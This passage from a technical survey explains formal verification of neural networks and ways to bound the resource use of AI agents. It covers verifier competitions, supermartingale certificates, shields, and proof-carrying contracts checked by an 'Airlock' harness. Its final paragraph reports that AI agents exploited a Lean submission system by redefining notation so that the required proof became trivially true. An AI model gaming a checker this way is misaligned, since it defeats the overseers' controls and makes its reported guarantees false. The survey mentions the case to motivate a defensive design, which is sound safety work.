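Branch-and-bound splits the region and bounds each part separately. If x lies in [−1, 0], both ReLUs return zero and the fan is off. If x lies in [0, 1], the first ReLU returns x, and taking α = 1/2 for the second gives v ≤ x − (x − 1/2) = 0.5. The larger of the two bounds is 0.5, so a single split makes the overall bound exact.

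In general, the algorithm discards every part on which it has proved the limit and splits the others again. It can split the range of an input, or split on whether a particular ReLU returns zero or passes its value on. α,β-CROWN first searches for a violation with gradient methods, then tries a bound without splitting. It splits only if the search finds no violation and the bound doesn't prove the limit. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, but the number of parts can still grow exponentially, which is consistent with the NP-completeness results in the previous section. By default, α,β-CROWN stops refining its bounds after 360 seconds. If a verification run runs out of time, the answer is "unknown".

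### Current sizes, times and failures

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared six tools on 12 standard closed-loop problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 steps. Their own tool, CLIPPER, applies branch-and-bound to the unrolled system. A selection of the results:

| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
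| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Failed | Failed |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Failed | Failed |

The number of variables is a poor guide to difficulty, since the docking problem is hard despite having only four. The slowest successful tool took more than four and a half hours on the unicycle problem. A failure means the tool crashed or its over-approximation was too loose, so it isn't evidence that the system is unsafe. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six of the eight problems where it holds.

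By default, CLIPPER describes the reachable states at each step by a box, which loses the relationships between variables and between steps, as the intervals did for the cooled room. Where the boxes are too loose, it switches to linear bounds across several steps. It can also split the range of a state in the middle of a run. For the same number of parts, splitting mid-run made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states. All these proofs are about models that move in discrete time steps, so they don't cover what a real aircraft does between steps.

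Open-loop tools can handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems in the main track. The previous year's report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), covered eight teams. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters, but its problems concern only small changes to particular images, in some cases to a single pixel. The competition's aircraft collision-avoidance networks have only 300 neurons each, but their problems cover wide ranges of positions and speeds.

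Some small questions are still too hard to answer. One benchmark comes from six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Its designer ran the verifier α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 questions about these classifiers, and 2,994 remained unanswered.

The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They counted 955 such answers from Agate, an unfinished newcomer, and one from α,β-CROWN. A bound is only as reliable as the program that computes it, and the organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

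### The largest violation in a power grid

A worst-case calculation can also measure the size of an error. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) studied networks that take the electricity demand across a grid as input and predict how to run the grid cheaply. They wanted an upper bound on the violation, which is the amount by which a prediction breaks a physical limit such as a generator's maximum output, for all demands between 60 and 100 percent of their nominal values. Their networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons each, for grids of 57 to 793 buses (the points where lines, generators and consumers connect).

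They ran a binary search over thresholds, testing each one with α,β-CROWN. If the tool proves that the violation never exceeds the threshold, the threshold becomes the new upper bound. If the tool finds an input whose violation exceeds the threshold, or runs out of time, the search tries a higher threshold and leaves the upper bound unchanged. The final upper bound is therefore guaranteed, but it may be far above the true maximum.

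These are the results for one type of network on the largest grid, in multiples of a reference value for the grid:

| Violation | Training | Largest in 5,000 tests | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator power | Ordinary | 0.75 | 3,820 |
| Generator power | With worst-case penalty | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Voltage | Ordinary | 0.01 | 53.0 |
| Voltage | With worst-case penalty | 0.05 | 0.35 |

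For the ordinary network, the true worst violation of generator power is between 0.75 and 3,820, a range too wide to be of much use to an operator. Giraud and colleagues attribute such ranges to loose linear bounds and to time limits of 100 seconds for the smaller grids and 300 seconds for the larger ones.

The worst-case penalty made the guaranteed bound on the violation about 800 times smaller. During training, a fast linear method computed an upper bound on the violation, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to reduce it. The new network did no better on the tests, so much of the improvement may come from the network being easier to analyse. Training took 28 hours instead of 20. On the 57-bus grid, the same approach lowered the bound on line overloads from 10.96 to zero, which proves that the network predicts no overloaded lines for any demand in the region.

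### Assuming a limit on errors

Weakly-hard analysis assumes a limit on errors rather than proving one. The limit is the (m, K) constraint from the first section, which allows at most m errors in any K consecutive steps. The analysis then proves that the machine stays safe under every pattern of errors within that limit. An error might be a missed deadline, when the controller's command arrives too late to use, or a wrong reading from a camera.

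Take a robot that has to stay within 2 metres of a line and starts within 1 metre of it. A correct step halves its distance from the line, and an error increases the distance by at most half. Assume at most one error in any three steps. The following limits then always hold:

| Most recent error | Distance is at most |
|---|---|
| None in the last two steps | 1 m |
| In the last step | 1.5 m |
| In the step before last | 0.75 m |

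Checking each possible step is enough to prove this. From the first row, a correct step leaves the robot within 0.5 metres, and an error takes it to at most 1.5 metres, which is within the second row's limit. The assumption rules out another error from the second or third row, so the distance falls to at most 0.75 metres after the next step and at most 0.375 metres after the one following. The robot therefore never gets further than 1.5 metres from the line, however long it runs.

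If the assumption allowed two errors in any three steps, the proof would fail. Two errors in a row can take the robot to 2.25 metres. Repeating two errors and one correct step multiplies the distance by 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.125 each time, so the distance would grow without limit.

The safety proof doesn't show that the assumption is true, so someone has to justify it separately. The engineers who schedule the processor can often justify the assumption about missed deadlines from the longest possible running time of each task. Whoever supplies the vision network is responsible for wrong camera readings, which are much harder to limit. Verification tools can show that small changes to a particular image don't change the network's answer, but they can't show that the answer is right in every scene the robot will meet.

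A low error rate in tests isn't enough either. If each reading independently had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about one in 234 windows of ten readings would contain two or more errors. Real errors also cluster, because the same fog or glare affects many images in a row. A timer can at least detect a missed deadline, but a robot usually can't detect a wrong camera reading.

The analysis also needs a limit on how much harm each error can do. The proof for the robot assumes that an error increases the distance by at most half. If a wrong reading could make the robot drive off at full speed, a limit on the number of errors would not be enough.

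### Why these calculations don't reach language-model agents

Verification tools are far from handling a network the size of a language model. The 2026 competition included two vision transformers, with two and three layers, which the α,β-CROWN team had deliberately made shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify. In the competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier with 128 hidden units reads those numbers. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model.

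An agent also runs its network far more often than a typical controller does. A language model needs one pass per token, so 40 tool calls of 500 tokens each take 20,000 passes, compared with at most 50 steps in the closed-loop tests. Unrolling the loop also requires equations for the environment, and nobody has equations for what a customer will write next. Bounds that covered every possible message would be too loose to be useful because the input region would be so large.

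Without a cap, no limit exists for an agent that samples from the full set of probabilities, so even an exact calculation wouldn't find one.

The cycle test isn't practical either, because the text in the agent's context makes the full graph too large to search. An analyst can instead draw a graph of the harness alone and assume that the model could take any arrow. This makes the test practical, but it finds a bound only if the harness itself prevents every cycle that contains an error.

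## Functions that prove a bound on total cost

The cycle test and the unrolled formula both examine the possible runs. A single function of the state can also give a bound, and checking it requires looking at only one step at a time. This works even with infinitely many states and no horizon.

### Counting down the cost

Let V give a number V(s) ≥ 0 to every state s that the system can reach. Suppose that every possible step from a state s to a state s′, at cost c, satisfies

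V(s′) ≤ V(s) − c.

Then the total cost of every run is at most V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. To prove this, rewrite the condition as c ≤ V(s) − V(s′) and add it up over the first n steps. The values in the middle cancel, which leaves

c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ V(s₀) − V(sₙ) ≤ V(s₀),

because V(sₙ) is not negative. This holds for every n, so it holds for infinite runs too. V is a certificate: anyone can check the two conditions without knowing where V came from.

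Both conditions are needed. Suppose an agent makes one call per step forever, and let V be minus the number of calls so far. This V satisfies the inequality but becomes negative, and the agent's total number of calls is infinite.

The last column of the refund graph in the previous section is a certificate. It gives the most errors still to come, which falls by at least one at every rejection and never rises, so its starting value of 2 bounds the number of errors in any run. Whenever a single bound holds for all runs, the largest cost still to come is a valid V. Finding a V and proving that it works is difficult, and the undecidability results mean that no method can do this for every system.

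A formula can cover cases that no single finite graph can. Suppose a customer pastes in a list of order numbers, and the harness allows three lookup attempts for each. Let n be the number of orders not yet started and r the number of attempts left on the current order. Then V = 3n + r is a certificate for the number of lookups. Each attempt uses one call and lowers r by at least one. Moving to the next order lowers n by one and sets r to 3, so V does not rise. The agent therefore makes at most 36 lookups for twelve order numbers, and the same proof covers a list of any length.

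The simplest V is the number of rounds left before a cap. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) uses such a counter to prove that its loop halts whatever the model writes.

### Ranking functions and prepaid credit

If every step costs 1, V bounds the number of steps, and computer scientists call it a ranking function. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) traces such progress measures for software to Robert Floyd's 1967 work.

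Automated resource analysis extends the idea to other resources. *Expected-Cost Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Semantics-Level Adaption of Optional Stopping Theorems* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) uses a small programming language in which the command tick(c) marks each place where a program uses c units of a resource. The analysis looks for a function V, called the potential, a term from Robert Tarjan's amortized analysis. Potential works like credit set aside in advance. In the lookup example, every order number arrives with three credits and every attempt spends one, so the credits present at the start cover the whole run.

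### When V falls only on average

No V can satisfy the inequality for the uncapped retry loop, in which each lookup costs 1 and succeeds with probability 1/2. A failed lookup leaves the agent in the same state, so V would have to be at most V − 1.

A weaker condition averages over the possible outcomes of a step:

E[V(s′)] ≤ V(s) − E[c].

Functions of this kind are called supermartingale certificates, because a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. The proof adds up the steps as before, but it uses expectations, so it gives the weaker conclusion that the *expected* total cost is at most V(s₀).

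For the retry loop, let V be 2 while the agent is still trying and 0 once a lookup has succeeded. After one attempt, the expected value of V is ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1, which equals the starting value of 2 minus the attempt's cost of 1. The expected total cost is therefore at most 2, which is also the true average.

If V falls by at least ε on average at each step, it is a ranking supermartingale, and the expected number of steps is at most V(s₀)/ε. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) credits the idea to Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan, who introduced it in 2013 to prove that programs end almost surely. *Cost Analysis of Nondeterministic Probabilistic Programs* (2019) covers general costs and adds a rule for lower bounds on the expected cost, which helps show how loose an upper bound is.

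In an example from Wang and colleagues with infinitely many states, a program repeatedly adds a random number between −1 and 2 to x, at a cost of 1 each time, until x reaches a target d. The average step is 1/2, so V = 2(d − x) + 4 falls by 1 per step on average. The 4 keeps V from going negative, since the last step can overshoot d by up to 2. Starting from x = 0, the expected cost is at most 2d + 4. The program's cost has no fixed limit across all runs, because it can draw any number of negative numbers in a row.

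For the retry loop, with its average of 2, Markov's inequality limits the probability of 10 or more calls to 2/10. More information about the total gives a better limit:

| What the analyst knows about the retry loop | Limit on the probability of 10 or more calls |
|---|---|
| The average is 2 (Markov's inequality) | 0.2 |
| The average and the variance are both 2 (Chebyshev's inequality) | 0.031 |
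| The average of 1.8ᶜ is 9, where C is the number of calls | 0.025 |
| The full distribution | 0.002 |

The last figure is exact, because the agent makes a tenth call only if the first nine fail, which has probability 1/512. The third row applies Markov's inequality to 1.8ᶜ instead of C, which gives long runs more weight. None of the rows gives a limit that holds on every run.

The certificate requires a success probability of at least 1/2 at every attempt, whatever happened before, and a database outage violates this requirement. The attempts do not have to be independent.

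### Limiting the probability of an overrun

A supermartingale can also bound a probability directly. Suppose a non-negative function V₀ does not rise on average inside a region I of acceptable states and is at least 1 everywhere outside it. The probability that a run starting in state s₀ ever leaves I is at most V₀(s₀). This follows from Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality from a single moment to a whole run. Under Ville's inequality, a non-negative supermartingale that starts at v ever reaches 1 with probability at most v. The region and its function together are called a stochastic invariant.

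In the retry loop, let I contain the states with fewer than nine failures and the states in which a lookup has succeeded. Let V₀ be 1/2⁹⁻ᵏ after k failures and 0 after a success. A failure doubles V₀ and a success sets it to 0, so its average stays the same. V₀ starts at 1/512, which is the exact probability of ten or more calls. This is lower than Markov's 0.2 because the state includes the number of failures.

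In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and colleagues apply the method to the gambler's ruin, the counter from the first section that starts at 10, rises with probability 0.51 and falls with probability 0.49. They choose a ceiling y, let I contain the values below y, and set

V₀(x) = (1 − (49/51)ˣ) / (1 − (49/51)ʸ).

This function equals 0 at zero and 1 at the ceiling, and its average does not change from step to step. With y = 50, V₀(10) is about 0.38, so the counter reaches 50 with probability at most 0.38.

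A second function, V₁(x) = y − x, rules out the possibility that the counter stays between 1 and 49 forever. The counter rises by 0.02 per step on average, so V₁ falls by the same amount, and the counter leaves the range after at most 40/0.02 = 2,000 steps on average. If it does not leave at the top, it has reached zero, so it reaches zero with probability at least 0.62. Raising the ceiling to 100 improves this bound to 0.66, and raising it to 200 gives 0.6702. The true value is about 0.6703.

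V₁ measures the counter's distance to the ceiling, even though the aim is to prove that the counter reaches zero. The counter drifts upward, so a function that measured its distance to zero could not decrease on average. Because V₁ decreases as the counter rises, the ceiling has to be finite so that V₁ can reach zero.

Abate and colleagues prove that stochastic invariants can come as close as desired to the true probability of meeting any requirement that does not depend on a run's first few steps, and can match it exactly in a finite system. This result covers "only finitely many errors" but not "at most three errors", because deleting one early error can change whether a run meets the second requirement. Adding an error counter to the state fixes this, because the state then records how many errors have already occurred.

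### Proving that errors stop without limiting their number

A Streett certificate, named after a type of automaton, proves a statement about two sets of states, A and B. The function V must

- fall by at least ε on average at every state in A that is not in B;
- rise by at most some constant M on average at states in B;
- not rise on average anywhere else.

If V is also non-negative, then almost surely the run either visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often.

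For the refund agent, let A be the rejected refunds and B the arrivals of new customer messages. The certificate then proves that rejections almost surely stop unless messages keep arriving forever. Every customer eventually stops writing, so the rejections stop too. But each message can raise V by M, which allows more rejections, and the proof doesn't limit the number of messages. It therefore gives the operator no bound on total rejections to use in a budget.

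When B is empty, V can never rise on average, and it also bounds the expected number of errors by V(s₀)/ε. So no certificate of this form exists when the expected number of errors is infinite, even if the errors almost surely stop.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets 1 dollar at a time on a fair coin. The casino lends without limit, but while the gambler is in debt the chance of winning each bet drops to (1 − ε)/2. Each round that begins without debt counts as an error. Until the first debt, this is the evenly balanced random walk from the first section, so the gambler almost surely goes into debt, but the expected time until then is infinite. From a debt of 1 dollar, the chance of ever getting out is (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or about 82 percent for ε = 0.1. Each time the gambler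 goes into debt, there is then about an 18 percent chance of never getting out, so the errors almost surely stop eventually. Their expected number is still infinite, because every round before the first debt is an error.

Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues developed certificates that cover this case. They break the claim into separate proofs that the process almost surely enters certain regions and has some chance of staying there. For systems whose states can be listed, even in an infinite list, a certificate that satisfies their rules exists whenever the errors almost surely stop. This is a strong result for proving that the number of errors is finite, but it is of very little use for budgets.

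### Finding the function

The oldest automatic approach fixes the form of V and solves for its coefficients. For the lookup example, take V = an + br with unknown a and b. An attempt must lower V by at least 1, which requires b ≥ 1. Starting a new order replaces one unit of n with three units of r, which requires a ≥ 3b. These two inequalities cover all of the infinitely many states, and their smallest solution is b = 1 and a = 3, the certificate used above.

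Polynomials work in a similar way, but the algebra is harder. Abate and colleagues use a theorem about positive polynomials to turn the conditions into constraints on the coefficients, and then give these to Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver. Their results for the gambler's ruin show what a higher degree buys:

| Degree of the polynomials | Proved probability of reaching zero | Time |
|---|---|---|
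| 2 | at least 0.380 | 9 s |
| 3 | at least 0.545 | 10 s |
| 4 | at least 0.601 | 24 s |
| 5 | at least 0.621 | 88 s |

The true value is 0.670. The ideal V₀ is an exponential function, which polynomials approximate only roughly. An exponential form gave an upper bound of 0.671. All this work is for one counter with two possible moves. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) develops a different certificate for the same class of requirements and also tests it on random walks.

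A neural network can replace the polynomial. Abate, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, train a network as V on a sample of states. A solver then searches all states for one where a condition fails. If it finds one, that state is added to the sample and training resumes. If the solver proves that none exists, the network is a certificate. Training doesn't have to be rigorous, because the proof depends only on the final check. In their tests, the version that used the program's formulas during training gave probability bounds that were tighter than or comparable to those of an existing method for linear certificates. A version that learned from samples alone matched that method in over half the cases.

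The check is the limiting step, because constraint solvers scale poorly to large networks and bound propagation, the method from the previous section, gives loose bounds over large regions. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) builds bounds into the training for systems that move randomly in continuous time. It produced valid certificates for a test problem in three to five dimensions, where an earlier method found none, but five dimensions was the limit.

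The survey *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an alternative that derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples instead of using a solver. This scales better, but the conditions may fail on a small fraction of states. The guarantee therefore can't prove a bound on every run, because a single such state on a loop can make the total cost infinite.

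### Value functions from reinforcement learning

Many reinforcement learning algorithms, which train an agent with numerical rewards, already estimate something close to a certificate. This is the value function, which gives the expected sum of future rewards from each state. If every tool call earns a reward of −1, the negative of the value function is the expected number of calls remaining. This function satisfies the averaged condition exactly, provided it is finite.

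Most algorithms used in practice discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1, which breaks the equality. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose rewards so that a discounted value function still encodes a Streett certificate. In one design, the agent earns 1 for each step in a target region, which consists of B and the states from which the run almost surely never visits A or B again. As the agent approaches the region, discounting shrinks the coming rewards less, so the value rises on average. The certificate is the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), minus the actual value, so it falls as the value rises.

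The theorem assumes that the agent almost surely reaches the target region and that the expected time to get there from any error state is at most some number H. The certificate then falls by at least (1 − γ)γᴴ⁻¹ on average at each error. This certificate would give a poor bound on cost. With B empty, γ = 0.99 and H = 100, its value can be as high as 63 for a run that starts in an error state, and its guaranteed average fall is 0.0037 per error. Dividing 63 by 0.0037 gives a bound of about 17,000 on the expected number of errors, but the assumption alone already gives a bound of 100.

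The experiments used a simulated robot on a slippery 20 × 20 grid, where a move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and sideways otherwise. For each of eight requirements, Abate and colleagues compared a policy that satisfies it almost surely with one that does not. They computed the value functions exactly by solving linear equations. These gave valid certificates for all eight good policies and none of the bad ones, and the results matched those of PRISM, a standard probabilistic model checker, in every case. On a grid of only 400 cells, PRISM can check these requirements without a certificate. The method would be useful for large or continuous systems, where a neural network has to approximate the value function, but the effect of approximation errors in such systems is still an open question.

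### When the model of the world is wrong

All the averages in these proofs come from an assumed model of the environment. If the database fails more often than the model allows, the real agent's total cost may exceed the proven bound.

Giacobbe and colleagues built a monitor that watches a single run for evidence that the certificate is wrong. The monitor places imaginary bets that V will fall by less than the certificate requires, and it raises an alarm if its wealth grows by a factor of 1/δ. If the certificate is right, no betting strategy can make money on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm is at most δ.

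For the retry loop, a monitor might start with 1 dollar and bet half its wealth on failure at each attempt. A failure multiplies its wealth by 1.5 and a success halves it. If the alarm goes off at 100 dollars, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent. During an outage, twelve failures in a row bring the wealth to about 130 dollars and trigger the alarm. By then the agent has made twelve calls. The alarm warns the operator that the bound on the average no longer applies, but something else has to stop the agent.

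### The 4/δ bound for models that work with a verifier

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) analyses a loop in which a language model writes code and a verifier checks it. It divides the work into four stages: generating the code, compiling it, finding the loop invariants that the proof needs, and running the final proof search. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the system repeats the stage if the attempt fails. The paper proves that the system finishes with probability 1, after 4/δ attempts on average.

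Let V be the number of stages left divided by δ. Each attempt has probability δ of completing a stage, and completing a stage lowers V by 1/δ, so V falls by exactly 1 per attempt on average. With four stages, V starts at 4/δ, so the expected number of attempts is 4/δ.

The paper also wrongly calls 4/δ, the average number of attempts, a "hard limit on computational costs" and a worst-case ceiling. For δ = 0.5, about 36 percent of runs in the paper's model need more than the average of 8 attempts. For δ = 0.1, about 42 percent need more than the average of 40. Unless δ = 1, no number of attempts is enough for every run.

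The paper's formula for long runs is also wrong. It bounds the probability of needing more than k attempts by a constant times (1 − δ)ᵏ, which would be right for one stage but not for four stages in sequence. With δ = 0.5 and k = 17, the formula gives at most 0.00006, while the true probability in the model is 0.006, about a hundred times higher. An engineer who used this formula to set a timeout would see far more timeouts than expected.

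The evidence for the theorem is 90,000 trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ from 0.1 to 0.9. All of them finished, and the averages came within 1 percent of 4/δ. Each trial added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without using a language model or verifier. All 90,000 together took about a tenth of a second. The trials confirm the arithmetic but do not test the assumption. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the trials were simulated and leave tests with real models to future work.

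The doubtful assumption is that δ stays the same however many attempts have failed. The paper cites success rates from other studies to show that realistic values lie between 0.36 and 0.88, but most of these rates are for first attempts across many problems. Such a rate can differ from the chance that the next attempt at a particular problem will succeed. Suppose a model always solves half of the problems and can never solve the other half, perhaps because it keeps writing code with an error it doesn't detect. Its first-attempt success rate is 0.5, so for a single stage the theory predicts an average of two attempts, but half of the runs never end.

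## Allowing only actions that leave enough resource to stop

A harness that blocks the 41st tool call keeps the refund agent within its limit, but it may leave a refund half processed without notifying anyone.

A better rule reserves enough calls to stop safely. Suppose that passing the case to a human takes at most two tool calls. If the harness allows ordinary calls only while at least three calls remain, the agent can make 38 of them and will always have two left for the handover. In general, a filter of this kind sits between the agent and its tools, and allows an action only if enough resource would remain to end safely after the action's worst outcome. The agent can choose among the allowed actions freely, whether well or badly.

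The filter can look up the answer in a table computed in advance. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to supply a proof with every action.

### Consumption Markov decision processes

Blahoudek, Brázdil and colleagues (2020), in *Qualitative Controller Synthesis for Consumption Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the table for machines that run on batteries. A Markov decision process is a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. In each state the agent picks an action, and chance then picks the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the state and the action. The consumption version adds three things:

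- a capacity, which is the most of the resource that the agent can hold;
- a consumption for each action in each state, which is a whole number and never negative;
- a set of reload states, where the resource returns to full capacity.

The agent's level is the amount of the resource it currently holds, and a run is safe if the level never drops below zero. For an electric car, the reload states are charging stations. The car never uses more than one full charge between stations, but its total consumption over a long run has no limit.

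An agent with one fixed budget can't recharge while it works, so its only reload state is the one it enters when it finishes. The model needs this state because all its runs are infinite, so a finished agent must be able to idle forever without running out. *Efficient Strategy Synthesis for MDPs with Resource Constraints* (Blahoudek, Novotný and colleagues, 2021) uses such a state to represent the end of a task. The capacity then bounds everything the agent spends until it finishes.

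### The least safe level

The least safe level L(s) of a state s is the smallest amount with which the agent can be sure of never running out. It satisfies

L(s) = min over actions a of [ c(s, a) + max over possible next states s′ of L(s′) ],

where c(s, a) is the consumption and a reload state counts as 0 on arrival. The formula takes a minimum over actions because the agent chooses them, and a maximum over next states because it has to be ready for the worst one. Probabilities don't appear in it. All that matters is which next states are possible.

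To compute the levels, the algorithm sets every L(s) to infinity and applies the formula to all states repeatedly until nothing changes. This takes at most as many rounds as there are states. The algorithm then checks the reload states, which are the charging stations in the car example. It removes any station from which a car with a full battery cannot be sure of reaching a usable station again, and recomputes the levels. The method assumes that every cycle of actions consumes some of the resource.

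Suppose an agent has a budget of 20 units. A step of work uses either 2 or 5 units, and the agent learns which only afterwards. Finishing uses 3. Because the model gives each action a single consumption value, the work action itself uses 0 units and leads to one of two intermediate states, where the agent then uses the 2 or 5 units. Blahoudek and colleagues modeled streets where traffic makes a car's consumption uncertain in the same way. The state "Finished" is the only reload state and counts as 0.

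| State | Possible actions | L after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Work (0 units), then a small or large bill; or finish (3 units) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Small bill | Pay 2 units, back to Ready | ∞ | 5 | 5 |
| Large bill | Pay 5 units, back to Ready | ∞ | 8 | 8 |

In Ready, 3 units are enough because the agent can finish at once. Work may lead to a large bill, which takes 5 units to pay and leaves the agent needing 3 more to finish, so the filter allows work only at level 8 or more. If every step uses 5 units, the level goes 20, 15, 10, 5, and the agent finishes after three steps. If every step uses 2, the level goes 20, 18, 16, 14, 12, 10, 8, 6, and the agent finishes after seven. Every other run has between three and seven steps.

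The proof that the filter always works uses the invariant that the level is never below the least safe level of the current state. Allowed actions preserve this invariant by definition. The filter never blocks every action, because the action that attains the minimum in the formula is always allowed. In the terms of the previous section, L is a cost certificate for the plan of stopping using as little resource as possible, and the agent's other plans don't need a certificate.

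L can be infinite. If the refund agent's handover call can fail any number of times, no number of reserved calls is sure to be enough for a safe ending. The designer then has to provide a safe ending with a fixed limit on resource use, for example by letting the harness place the case in a local queue.

### Computing the table quickly

The counter construction from the first section would also work here, but it multiplies the number of states by the capacity plus one. Blahoudek and colleagues proved in 2020 that an algorithm can avoid this increase and run in time polynomial in the size of the model and the number of *digits* in the capacity. A strategy needs only a few thresholds for each state, such as "work if the resource level is 8 or more, otherwise finish". The proof depends on refills being instant and complete. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for models in which an agent can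 regain the resource in arbitrary amounts.

The same algorithm can decide whether the agent can avoid running out on every run while also, almost surely, visiting a set of target states again and again. In one example, the agent has a capacity of 20 units and a risky action that reaches the target half the time. Trying the action, failing and returning to a reload state takes 10 units in total, so the agent should take the risk when it has at least 10 units and refill otherwise. It then reaches the target almost surely, because it can keep trying. If an opponent always picked the bad outcome, no strategy could guarantee reaching the target, but an agent following this one would still never run out.

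For the car, Blahoudek and colleagues modelled the streets of Manhattan between 42nd and 116th Street with 7,378 states. Adding the battery level to the state would produce 527,475 states at a capacity of 95. Beyond that capacity, their algorithm's running time stopped growing, while the number of states with the battery level included kept increasing. In a second test, with a rover and a helicopter on a grid, the algorithm solved a model with 160,000 states in under seven minutes on a desktop computer. The 2021 paper compares the algorithm with Storm, a general-purpose tool for analysing probabilistic systems, on 15 planning tasks for an underwater vehicle. Storm, which had to include the level in the state, was faster only on the small tasks.

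Planners can also look for the smallest capacity that is enough. *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning* (Cubuktepe, Blahoudek and Topcu, 2021) does this for teams that divide a set of targets among themselves, with examples of hundreds of vehicles and targets. In the 20-unit example, guaranteeing k work steps takes 5k + 3 units. Three steps take 18, and the remaining two units are too few to guarantee a fourth.

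### Shielding a learned policy

The table leaves open which of the allowed actions to take, and this choice can greatly affect how long the agent takes to reach its target. In the 2021 paper, Blahoudek and colleagues compared four strategies for an underwater vehicle on a 20 × 20 grid. None of the four ever runs out of energy, and all eventually reach the target with probability 1. The first picks at random among actions that need the same energy level. In 10,000 simulated runs, it never reached the target within 200 steps. A strategy that prefers the action most likely to make progress took 51 steps on average. The other two also ignore unlikely outcomes when looking for a way forward, but not when checking safety, and they took about 20 and 15 steps.

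Shielding gives this choice to a learned policy, such as a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The policy proposes an action, and a program called the shield checks it against the table and substitutes an allowed action if the current level is too low. As with an unconstrained model, the bound doesn't depend on the policy. Ciliberto and colleagues cite Bloem and colleagues (2015) on constructing shields and Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) on using them in reinforcement learning.

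A shield reduces performance when the worst case is far from the usual one. If every work step uses 2 units, an agent that knew this in advance could take eight steps and still finish, using 19 units in total. The shield stops it after seven, which is a small loss. But if the worst possible step uses 17 units instead of 5, the shield allows work only with 20 units left. After a single step that uses 2 units, it makes the agent finish, and 15 units go unused. A rare outcome that uses a lot of the resource can rule out most of the useful work even if it never happens. Designers can reduce the loss by capping how much each step can use. A policy trained without the shield may lose more, since it hasn't learned to plan around refusals.

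Wrong probabilities in the environment model do not affect the resource bound, because the least safe levels don't use them. But the bound can fail if the model understates how much of the resource a step can use. If a step can actually use 9 units and the agent takes it at level 8, the level falls to −1, and finishing brings the total use to 24 units when only 20 were available. Omitting a possible outcome is just as dangerous, and Blahoudek and colleagues note that their algorithms need the whole model. Overstating resource use is safe but wasteful.

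A harness can at least easily detect when the model understates resource use. A single action that uses more than 5 units refutes the model, whereas the betting monitor in the previous section needed evidence from many steps. If the action that uses 9 units occurs when 20 remain, the agent still has 11 and can finish. If only 8 remain, the harness detects the error too late.

### A proof with every tool call

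A table needs a finite list of states, which is hard to write for an agent that works with files, mailboxes and changing prices. Ciliberto and colleagues build instead on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. In this method, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running it. Finding a proof can take a long search, but checking one is mechanical, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier.

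In a proof-carrying contract, the parties agree on a condition C that must hold at all times, for example that a travel agent's commitments, including fees, never exceed 2,000 euros. Each tool comes with a model of everything that could happen during a call, including intermediate states and changes that other people cause. A program called the Airlock controls access to the tools. When the agent requests a call, the Airlock forms the statement that the agent has to prove:

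*In every state that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see, the tool's model allows at least one outcome, and every outcome it allows satisfies C.*

At least one outcome is required because a model may have none for a situation it doesn't cover, and "every outcome satisfies C" would then be trivially true.

The agent writes its proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Airlock runs the call only if the checker accepts the proof. Otherwise, the agent gets an error message and can try again. For a payment, the proof can be one line of arithmetic showing that the money already committed plus the most this payment can cost is at most 2,000 euros.

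The Airlock must form the statement itself, without using notation the agent supplies. Otherwise the agent could redefine the notation so that the statement means "true", which is easy to prove. Ciliberto and colleagues cite a case of AI agents exploiting a Lean submission system this way.

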